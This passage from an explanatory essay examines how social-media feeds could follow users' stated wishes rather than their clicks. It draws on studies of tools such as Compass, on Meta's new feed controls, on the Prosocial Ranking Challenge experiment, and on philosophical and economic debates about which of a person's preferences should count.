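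Participants found some wishes hard to put into words. One struggled to describe their own sense of humour. Another kept seeing posts in which people promoted tools without quite advertising them, but couldn't define such posts well enough to exclude them. Several suggested pointing to examples instead.

Other wishes were uncomfortable to write down. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when the people living through it could not avoid it. Someone who feels this way might type "less stressful news" and hope the system guesses which conflict they mean. People's wish to think well of themselves can distort survey answers, and it can also make their instructions vaguer.

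Participants loaded their feeds between 8 and 264 times a week, with a median of 68, so most used them regularly during the study. One said they would make their college sports feed their default if they could keep it. But everyone received $50 for completing the interviews, and El Malki and colleagues did not follow participants afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that use might look different over a longer period.

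A participant who was otherwise very happy with Bonsai complained that it didn't learn from what they did on Bluesky. They wanted more control but also wanted to stay lazy, and suggested a hybrid that would split the work between the user and the algorithm.

### Correcting the feed as people scroll

*Compass* describes a hybrid of this kind, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Its designers observed that people forget their settings while their behaviour keeps changing the feed. Users name a topic and choose "See more" or "Avoid", so the software doesn't have to interpret a word like "less". A language model then lists the kinds of video the topic might include.

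Compass then collects feedback while the user scrolls. When a video is a borderline match, a small notice lets her say whether she wants more like it. If she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests adding games to her "Avoid" list. It also occasionally summarises what she has been watching so that she can reconsider her choices.

Compass checks what share of the videos from the past 48 hours matches each "See more" topic. When the share drops below 6%, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and watches and likes them on the user's behalf, so that YouTube's recommender infers an interest in the topic. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts a matching video into the feed itself. It also removes videos that match "Avoid" topics before they appear.

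The researchers tested Compass on 15 people, recruited through personal contacts and word of mouth. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a stripped-down version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Each person could complete up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The table gives averages per participant.

| Measure | Compass | Manual version |
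|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a "See more" topic | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times the participant refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Sense of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

All of these differences except the one in usability were statistically significant, even with so few participants. Compass users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that Compass made the feed less varied.

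The low effort depended on where the controls were. Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements from within the feed. People with the manual version seldom opened the separate page, even though their feeds matched their wishes less well, and one forgot the system existed.

The researchers attribute much of the gain in matching videos to automatic correction. The versions differed in both the prompts to reflect and the automation, so the study can't show how much the prompts would achieve on their own. The gap between the groups was widest at the beginning, and the manual feeds improved by about six percentage points more per session. They were still behind at the end, but a longer study might have found a smaller difference.

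The researchers detected no difference between the groups for "Avoid" topics, which is the relevant result for a request such as "less stressful news". Both versions hid videos that matched an "Avoid" topic, so the comparison tested only whether Compass's other features add anything, not whether hiding those videos helps.

The study also rarely tested cases where people's ideals conflicted with their impulses. Participants asked for things like *Malcolm in the Middle*, the history of the Beatles and the Champions League. Those who got more of what they asked for also spent a disproportionate share of their time watching it, so their requests largely matched their behaviour. Someone who asks for lectures but watches pranks would be a harder test for the system.

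Participants received $80 and were told not to use YouTube on the same account outside the sessions, so at most two and a half hours of ordinary viewing could pull their feeds away from their stated preferences. Some people spend more time than that on their phones every week. Compass works only on desktop computers, and nobody has tested whether people would keep using it without being paid. Participants did reject fewer of its prompts as the sessions went on, which is mildly encouraging.

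### Meta's controls in 2025 and 2026

Instagram began testing Your Algorithm on Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, according to Social Media Today. Instagram announced in a June update to *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* that the tool also covered the main feed. The tool shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. Instagram first fills in the list from what people do in the app, so users are editing the platform's guess about them. A user who leaves a topic on the list may endorse it or may not have noticed it.

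On Threads, Meta's text-based network, requests expire. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that users write a public post starting "Dear Algo", followed by what they want more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Anyone can repost the request to apply it to their own feed. A public post suits a request for more podcasts better than a request to see less about a war. In June, Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) introduced Your Algo, which keeps requests private. It comes closest of all these controls to accommodating "this week", because users can choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days.

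Facebook's controls followed on 13 October 2026. Users can add and manage topics. After pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, they may also get a follow-up question they can answer in their own words. Language models interpret the answers, and Meta says recommendations change within the same session.

A feed can respond to a request quickly without giving it much weight. In the earlier example, the photograph would move to the top as soon as the user made her request, but the taunt would still overtake it on Wednesday. Meta says that it combines the text with "everything we already understand about what you enjoy", but doesn't say how much weight the text gets or how long an instruction lasts. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* found the same gap in the announcement of Dear Algo, which also didn't explain how several requests interact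 or what happens when one expires. Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?* that users can influence Facebook's recommendations, but its ranking systems still determine what appears.

Expiry on Threads may also affect requests for more of a topic differently from requests for less. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that engaging with many of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them (quoted in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*). A successful request for podcasts can therefore keep affecting the feed after its three days, through the clicks it produced. A successful request for fewer stressful news stories produces no clicks on them, and the user's older record of reading about disasters remains when the request expires.

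In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. Trattner argues that platforms should follow some instructions exactly instead of weighing them against other signals. If a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last the month, even if she reads a related article. A softer "show less" can remain adaptive as long as users know what it means. Trattner adds that platforms should tell people what will fill the space left in their feeds.

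This would settle what happens when behaviour conflicts with a clear instruction. But it would make misinterpretations more serious, because a firm rule against stressful news could hide a flood warning for the user's own street. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect, and wants platforms to explain how they have interpreted a request and let users correct the interpretation. He would also exempt search and followed accounts from the rule, so the user could still look for the warning and find it.

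According to Trattner, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that user feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to help judge compliance with the act.

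### Whether people use the controls, and whether they work

Few people use the older controls, according to platform staff at the 2024 workshop. *Compass* cites evidence that only a small fraction of users build a feed on the platforms that allow it. Social Media Today predicts that people won't use Instagram's new tool either, but offers no data. Typing a sentence is easier than finding a menu, so the older figures may underestimate how many people will use the new tools. But some participants forgot or neglected the manual version of Compass, which suggests that making preferences easy to express isn't enough if people have to leave the feed to find the control.

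People also have less reason to use controls that appear to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues cite research by Mozilla as evidence that feedback controls are often ineffective, and the Compass paper cites earlier work that found negative feedback had a limited effect on YouTube. Two of Bonsai's participants complained that they had asked Twitter or Bluesky to show less of something and kept seeing it, while another said that pressing "not interested" on Twitter worked.

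Personal experience is a poor guide to whether the control works, because users are most likely to ask for fewer disaster videos during a week full of disasters. The number of these videos will probably fall the week after, whether or not the control does anything, and the user may credit the control. If the next week is worse, the number might rise even though the control kept out half of the videos.

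Trattner proposes checking whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline, and whether an excluded topic returns before the exclusion expires. A suitable baseline would be people who made the same request at the same time but whose request was randomly chosen to be ignored. Platforms could easily run this experiment, and outsiders could approximate it with a browser extension that blocks some requests before they reach the platform. The test should continue after the first session, because a control like "show less" can change the next ten posts but have no effect a week later.

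Even a control that passes this test may not make anyone better off. A feed can show exactly half as many disaster videos and leave its user just as anxious. Trattner points out that claims about mental health need separate evidence.

### Liking and skipping to train the feed

Users were steering their feeds through their behaviour long before they could type instructions. Earlier research cited in *Compass* found that people deliberately rewatch, like, dislike and search for videos to influence what they see next. Platforms encourage this. For example, Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists "Like" among the ways to customise recommendations, alongside "Not Interested" and the tool for choosing topics.

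When someone likes a post to steer their feed, they are stating a preference, but the platform records it as engagement. The ranking formula can't distinguish that like from one given without thinking or out of politeness to a friend. Some people also hold back from engaging because it might affect their feed. One participant in the Bonsai study normally hesitated to like or reply to posts in case it harmed their future feed, and enjoyed doing both freely when the feed followed only written instructions. Another avoided following people just to show support, because doing so would change the feed.

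For people who are good at controlling what they click, a feed ranked by engagement already follows their considered wishes to some extent. One participant said they got a really good feed on Twitter and credited their self-control over what they clicked. Others described the effort as a burden, or said that lingering on one post had filled their feed with a subject that hardly interested them. A platform that averages over all these users will give a careful instruction the same weight as a moment's distraction.

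The Compass study is a small experimental test of how beliefs about a button affect its use. People with the full version liked and disliked videos significantly more often than people with the manual one. The researchers attribute this to the fact that pressing a button could immediately bring up a suggested preference, while on YouTube alone the same press has a delayed effect and no visible response. If they are right, the number of likes a video gets depends partly on what viewers think a like will do. A company that advertises liking as a way to shape the feed could therefore see engagement rise without anyone enjoying the videos more.

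Typed requests could free people from having to use likes to tell the feed what to show them, but only if the platform doesn't also treat likes as requests. According to Hayes, the main algorithm on Threads still learns from what someone engages with after she has asked for more of a topic, so she has to be as careful about what she clicks as before.

Compass goes furthest in training the feed, because its background tab produces searches, views and likes that no person made. This helps the individual user, whose intentions YouTube would otherwise miss. But if millions of people used such a tool, YouTube's models would learn from videos nobody watched, and its watch-time figures would include them. The company might then start to discount viewing that looks automated. Compass could still insert and remove videos in the user's browser, which doesn't depend on YouTube's cooperation in the same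 way, but YouTube's own recommendations would go back to following the user's clicks.

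## Whose ideals does the feed serve?

Suppose a man types "more documentaries, less reality television" into his feed and then watches reality television on five evenings out of six. A feed that ranks by his viewing will soon drop the documentaries, while one that ranks by his request will hide most of what he watches. The right ranking depends on whether his stated wish should count for more than what he chooses to watch.

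### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people want to have some desires and to be rid of others. He called these wishes *second-order desires*. He compared two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't drive him to act, while the other is content to have it. Only the unwilling addict acts against what he himself wants, because he has sided with his wish to stop.

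If the man who asks for documentaries is like the unwilling addict, offering him more reality television strengthens a desire he rejects, so the feed should follow his request. But the request alone doesn't show that he is like the addict. He may love reality television and want an occasional documentary for variety, or he may think documentaries are what educated people watch. To apply Frankfurt's view, a designer would have to ask whether he wants to stop wanting reality television. An answer to Khambatta and colleagues' question about what people would "ideally" want to read wouldn't show this.

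Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still just a desire, and is no more truly the person's own for being about another desire. The man may have absorbed his low opinion of reality television from his parents, and might reject it if he examined it. A defender of Frankfurt can answer that a wish gains authority by surviving scrutiny. If the man still makes the request after a month of documentaries, and after thinking about why he makes it, he has a better claim to have endorsed it than a one-tap survey can establish.

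Economists have reached a similar position without appealing to layers of desire. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. It lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: people choose passively, the options are complicated, people have little experience of them, someone else is marketing them, and the good and bad effects of a choice come at different times. The man's feed could involve all five. Autoplay starts the next episode for him, the catalogue has too many titles to compare, he has seen few documentaries, studios advertise their reality shows, and the fun comes tonight while the benefit of anything he learns comes later.

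Designers still needn't believe whatever people say. Reported preferences are one of six kinds of evidence that Beshears and colleagues want to combine. In a passage from their paper quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008), they give self-reports only "some standing" and put more weight on choices people make after long experience. In the man's case, a platform could switch off autoplay so that he has to pick each programme, let him try a range of documentaries, and see what he watches a few months later. If he still watches reality television on five evenings out of six, the case for overriding his viewing is weaker than it was when he made the request.

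### Whether there is a settled wish to find

In experiments that began around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to argue that people often construct a preference while they answer, so the form of the question affects what they prefer.

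Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe similar results. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back for the same sums valued it at $7.12. A platform's list of interests could have the same effect. The man might never add reality television to an empty list, but he might leave it on a list that Instagram had filled in from his viewing.

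In another experiment, workers picked a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This was true whatever time of day the snack would arrive. So even when people are asked in advance, their mood at the time still affects their answers. The man might ask for documentaries on a Sunday afternoon, but for reality television if the same box appeared on Thursday night.

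Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an *inner rational agent*, a flawless reasoner with consistent preferences inside a shell of faulty psychology. They describe a man named Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no way to calculate which matters more, and if so, taking whichever is at the front is not an error of reasoning. So removing Joe's mistakes may not reveal any preference between cake and fruit.

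Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. A customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake by his own standards. YouTube's disappointed tennis fan made the same kind of mistake when he clicked on misleading titles, and a platform can demote such titles without a theory of his deeper self. The choice between documentaries and reality television is more like the choice between fruit and cake, where neither option is clearly a mistake.

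Infante and colleagues argue that identifying the inner agent with system 2 doesn't help. Psychologists who use the distinction think system 2 evolved later and assists when automatic processes run into difficulty, which gives no reason to expect it to have complete and consistent preferences. The objection also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, which assigns system 2 a definite value for the content. If Infante and colleagues are right, the man's request and his viewing may both be genuine, with no deeper ranking to decide between them. A designer would then have no grounds for calling either a mistake, and could best serve him by keeping both kinds of programme easy to find.

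The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can recognise some preferences as mistaken without believing in an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* discusses his example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that she would avoid the binges if she were fully rational. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising, but they still think his example makes sense only if there is an inner agent.

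*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to resolve this by defining a person's corrected preferences as those of the most similar possible version of her whose attitudes are consistent. Suppose the man intends to become better informed and believes that he must watch documentaries to do so and that the choice is up to him, but doesn't intend to watch them. He could become consistent either by forming that intention or by giving up the goal. If both changes are equally small, the definition doesn't determine which one is correct, as the article acknowledges. A designer who assumes that the man should keep the goal and change what he watches is adding his own judgement.

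The evidence that people construct preferences also weakens the case for relying on behaviour. Joe's choice depended on the layout of the counter, much as clicks depend on the order of a feed, so a platform that distrusts surveys for this reason can't treat viewing as a neutral alternative. Construction is also a matter of degree. MovieLens members forecast their own ratings fairly well, which would be surprising if their answers depended only on how the site had asked. A platform could ask the man in different ways and on different days, and follow only the wishes that recur. If he asks for documentaries on both Sunday and Thursday, and still wants them when he has to give something up for them, the question probably didn't create the wish.

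How a feed acts on such a wish also matters. Hausman and Welch, whom Infante and colleagues discuss, contrast rational persuasion with steering people by exploiting flaws in their decision-making. A feed could tell the man that he asked for documentaries and has since watched 12 hours of reality television, and offer to change the request or the recommendations. That would leave him more in control than quietly moving reality television to the bottom of the list.

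### Where the designer's view enters

When users haven't settled on what they want, a designer can easily decide for them. *Substitution* happens when the designer's view of what users should want replaces the users' own view. Economists who defer to people's choices can claim what Thoma (2020) calls "epistemic humility" about other people's interests. The same humility is a reason to worry about substitution even when the designer means well, because the designer may still be wrong about users' interests.

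One way to detect substitution is to check whether the ranking would change if users gave the opposite answers. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos fails this test because it applies however highly viewers rate them. Milli and colleagues' penalty on hostile tweets partly passes, because users' answers determined most of the order and the penalty only broke ties. A rule that fails the test can still be a good one, but a platform that overrules people who enjoyed a false video can't claim to be giving them what they asked for.

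Between asking users a question and showing them a feed, a designer makes at least five choices.

| Choice | Signs that users' views decided | Signs that the designer's view decided |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to ask | Rewording it gives similar results, and the platform fixed the wording before seeing which posts it would demote | The platform tried several wordings and kept the one that justified a change it already wanted |
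| Whose answers to use | A user's answer changes her own feed even when most people disagree with her | The platform follows only the people it considers good judges |
| What threshold to set | It reflects which mistakes users say they mind most | Engineers set it to demote as many posts as they think right |
| What weight to give the answers | It matches what users choose when they can set it themselves | The company sets it to protect visits or to reach a social goal |
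| What counts as success | Users' later judgements can stop a launch | The company launches when its own target improves, even if users rate the feed lower |

Setting a threshold for hiding videos requires a judgement about which mistakes matter more. Let *p* be the predicted probability that the man doesn't want a video, *H* how much it bothers him to see a video he doesn't want, and *L* how much it bothers him to miss one he does. Hiding the video is better on average if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the threshold for *p* is *L* ÷ (*L* + *H*). The threshold is 0.25 if seeing an unwanted video bothers him three times as much as missing a wanted one, and 0.75 if missing a wanted one bothers him three times as much as seeing an unwanted one. A video with a *p* of 0.5 would be hidden in the first case and shown in the second. A platform could ask users about *H* and *L*, whereas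 the researchers chose the one-coin cut-off in Kim and colleagues' study.

The majority's preferences can also override those of other users, as could have happened under Facebook's plan to aggregate users' answers about topics. If a designer cuts political posts for everyone because most people want fewer, the minority who want more don't get what they asked for, even though the designer hasn't imposed an ideal on them.

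A platform could find out how much weight users would give their stated preferences by offering a random group a slider between "what I ask for" and "what I watch", then comparing their settings with its default. The slider's starting position should vary at random, because many people will leave it where they find it.

How a company defines success can undo its other choices. It may word its question fairly and let users set the threshold, but then reject the result because visits fall. If it keeps only survey questions that predict whether people return, it is already favoring visits when it chooses the questions.

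### The same choices in an engagement feed

Supporters of redesigned feeds can reply that engagement ranking is a designer's choice too. Zuckerberg described the extra engagement with borderline posts as a "natural pattern", but Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Feeds*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute working group report, that ranking by engagement encourages creators to make posts that attract it. The design therefore shapes the behaviour that the platform then measures. Designers also choose how much each kind of engagement counts. X's engineers decided, without giving users a say, that a reply was worth ten likes.

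Thaler and Sunstein, the economist and the legal scholar who popularised "nudges", make a more general argument using the example of a cafeteria director, who has to put some food at the front. If the layout determines what customers take, she can't simply give them what they would have chosen anyway, because no such choice exists. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should choose the layout she thinks is best for them.

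The example shows that a feed can't be neutral, since something has to come first. But the director doesn't have to rely on her own judgement. She could let customers vote on the layout, change it at random each day, or give each customer a menu sorted as he likes. Someone would still have to choose among these methods, but customers would have more influence over the result.

Engagement ranking also does fairly well on the reversal test when the test uses users' behaviour instead of their answers. If the man stopped watching reality television, the feed would offer him less of it, whereas nothing he did would change a list of worthy sources that a designer had approved in advance. But he can't change which of his actions an engagement feed counts or how much weight it gives them. Both kinds of feed therefore involve designers' choices, and the comparison should be based on how far users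 can see, dispute and reverse those choices.

### An experiment whose goals the researchers chose

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested feeds designed for a social goal that users hadn't requested. The researchers mainly wanted to reduce *affective polarization*, the difference between how people feel about their own political party and how they feel about the other one. They held a contest for ranking algorithms, which a panel of academics judged on scientific interest and practicality. The team tested three algorithms from the contest and two it chose itself. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied the classifiers for those two and helped fund them.

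| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
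| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |

A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' usual ranking, and the experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election.

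With all five algorithms pooled, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants felt warmer toward the other party but also cooler toward their own. Reported experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that combined meaningful connections, useful learning, negative experiences and content people considered bad for the world. Well-being did not change significantly. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2.

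These effects are tiny. A drop of 0.038 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 48th and 49th percentile. Only 3,739 participants, about 40%, completed the final survey, although dropout didn't differ detectably between the algorithms. Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall further if a platform adopts such a ranking, partly because the experiment couldn't change the feeds on people's phones. By the same reasoning, people's experiences could also worsen more than they did in the experiment.

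Improving relations between the parties doesn't always worsen people's experiences. The algorithm that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization without significantly worsening experiences. Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that these two algorithms may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no proper cycle of user testing, and that more news about the other side may be depressing.

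Participants agreed to take part, but their wishes didn't determine what the algorithms promoted. In Diverse Approval, for example, a language model estimated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The researchers didn't systematically check these estimates against what real partisans thought. The algorithm also raised political posts to at least 15% of each batch, so someone who had cut politics to 5% of her feed would have seen at least three times as much.

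This may still be defensible as public policy. Infante and colleagues separate nudges that claim to help the person from nudges that serve a public goal. A government can encourage people to pay their taxes on time without claiming that late payers have misunderstood their own interests. If hostility between parties makes compromise harder for everyone, then what one user sees affects other people too, and a slightly less pleasant feed might be worth accepting for a more workable democracy.

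That defence depends on the public benefit, and the evidence for it is still thin. The experiment found no significant change in empathy for the other party or in support for partisan violence, though general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads people to support violence or undemocratic practices. If it doesn't, a small reduction in polarization is worth less.

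The defence also depends on who sets the goal. Infante and colleagues note that debate about nudges for public goals has focused on transparency and democratic accountability. A panel of academics can reasonably choose algorithms for volunteers in an experiment, but it has no mandate to choose them for a country. A legislature has a better claim, but a government with power over which political posts people see could abuse it, and in the United States a law granting that power might violate the First Amendment. Whoever sets the goal should at least disclose it, because a party member might be glad to feel warmer toward her opponents but furious to learn that her feed had made her feel less warmly toward her own party.

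Members of the team are working on software that would let Bluesky users choose such feeds. Anyone who chose one because of its purpose would be stating a preference for less hostility, which removes most of the worry about substitution. But making the feeds optional would weaken the public benefit, because the people most hostile to the other party are probably the least likely to choose one.

### Testing the proposed safeguards

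In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues propose rules to make platforms serve "long-term value", which they define as users' deliberative, forward-looking aspirations. This definition gives priority to the reflective self, so Infante and colleagues' doubts apply to it. Moehring and colleagues insist that predictions of long-term value be based on wishes expressed by users or a representative group of them. But they let each platform decide how to collect and use those wishes, so a platform would still make every choice in the table of designer's choices.

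Disclosure would expose some of those choices. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish their data sources, weights, measures of long-term value, and the targets by which they judge their product teams. The team targets would reveal the most about what a company counts as success. If a team's pay depends on how much time users spend on the platform, the team has little reason to launch a feed that users rate higher but use less. Moehring and colleagues also recommend audits, because a company could publish one set of targets and use another.

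Outsiders would learn less from the weights, because platforms would publish only the quartile each one falls in. In the earlier example of the taunt, the photograph and the doctor, raising the weight on predicted ratings from 0.1 to 0.4 moved the doctor from last place to first. Both weights are smaller than the one X gives a like, so both could easily fall in the lowest quartile. Outsiders would learn more if platforms published how often the survey term changes which posts reach the top.

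*A choice of rankers* would let the man pick a feed on Sunday that follows his requests and one on Thursday that follows his viewing. Moehring and colleagues want at least one option designed for long-term value. They warn that if the only alternative is a poor chronological feed, people will switch back to engagement ranking and the company can claim that they prefer it.

Defaults make even a fair choice hard to interpret. Suppose a platform randomly gives half its users a feed based on what they ask for and the other half a feed based on what they watch, and 5% of each group switch. If the platform had made one feed the default for everyone, it could have announced that 95% of users preferred it. The random assignment would show that most users kept whichever feed they were given.

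Moehring and colleagues want the feed designed for long-term value to be the default for minors, and they would let platforms draw on guidance from public health authorities to decide what that value is. Many people who accept others making this decision for children would reject it for themselves.

*An editable profile* would let the man remove reality television from the interests a platform has inferred. Trattner distinguishes this from a general reset, after which the system starts learning from behaviour again. A reset would do little for him, because he would probably watch a reality show the same evening and start rebuilding his old profile. A targeted removal would keep that interest out of his recommendations and leave the others unchanged.

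The platform would still have to decide how easily he could reverse the removal. If it takes one tap, he can cancel Sunday's request when his mood changes on Thursday. If it takes a day, he is held to that request even when he no longer wants it. The platform could ask him, when he makes the request, how hard it should be to undo. His preference on Sunday would still override his preference on Thursday, but at least he would have chosen the restriction himself. Trattner adds that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

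*Easy exit* limits the damage when a platform ignores its users' wishes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, so people can turn off personalisation and still follow the same accounts. Leaving a platform altogether is harder when friends are still on it, so people who stay don't necessarily approve of the feed.

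Dropout can also be a misleading measure of what users think of an algorithm. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, about 45% never made it into the final sample, mostly because they removed it within a week. Those who left that early can't have been reacting to the algorithms, because the researchers kept everyone's ranking unchanged for the first two weeks.

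Long-term comparison groups would provide evidence that short trials miss. Each year, a platform would keep a random group of users on its current design for at least 12 months while everyone else received the year's changes. It would publish how many people stayed in each group, their survey answers, and measures of harm or benefit. An independent auditor would check the comparison, because a platform could make its new system look better than it was by neglecting the old one.

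The comparison would measure the combined effect of a year's changes. If a platform introduced a good survey model and a more compelling autoplay in the same year, their effects could cancel out. Both groups would also use feeds designed by the company. If both feeds ranked by what the man watched, the results would not show how he would fare with a feed that ranked by what he asked for. Platforms could test this by adding a group whose members set the weights themselves.

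To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in well-being as small as 0.02 standard deviations, a platform would need about 20,000 survey responses from the comparison group and far more from everyone else. Large platforms could collect that many, but a survey in the app won't reach people who have quit. If a new design drives away the people it serves worst, average satisfaction among those who remain may rise. A platform should therefore choose at the start of the year whom to survey, and keep surveying those people by email if they leave.
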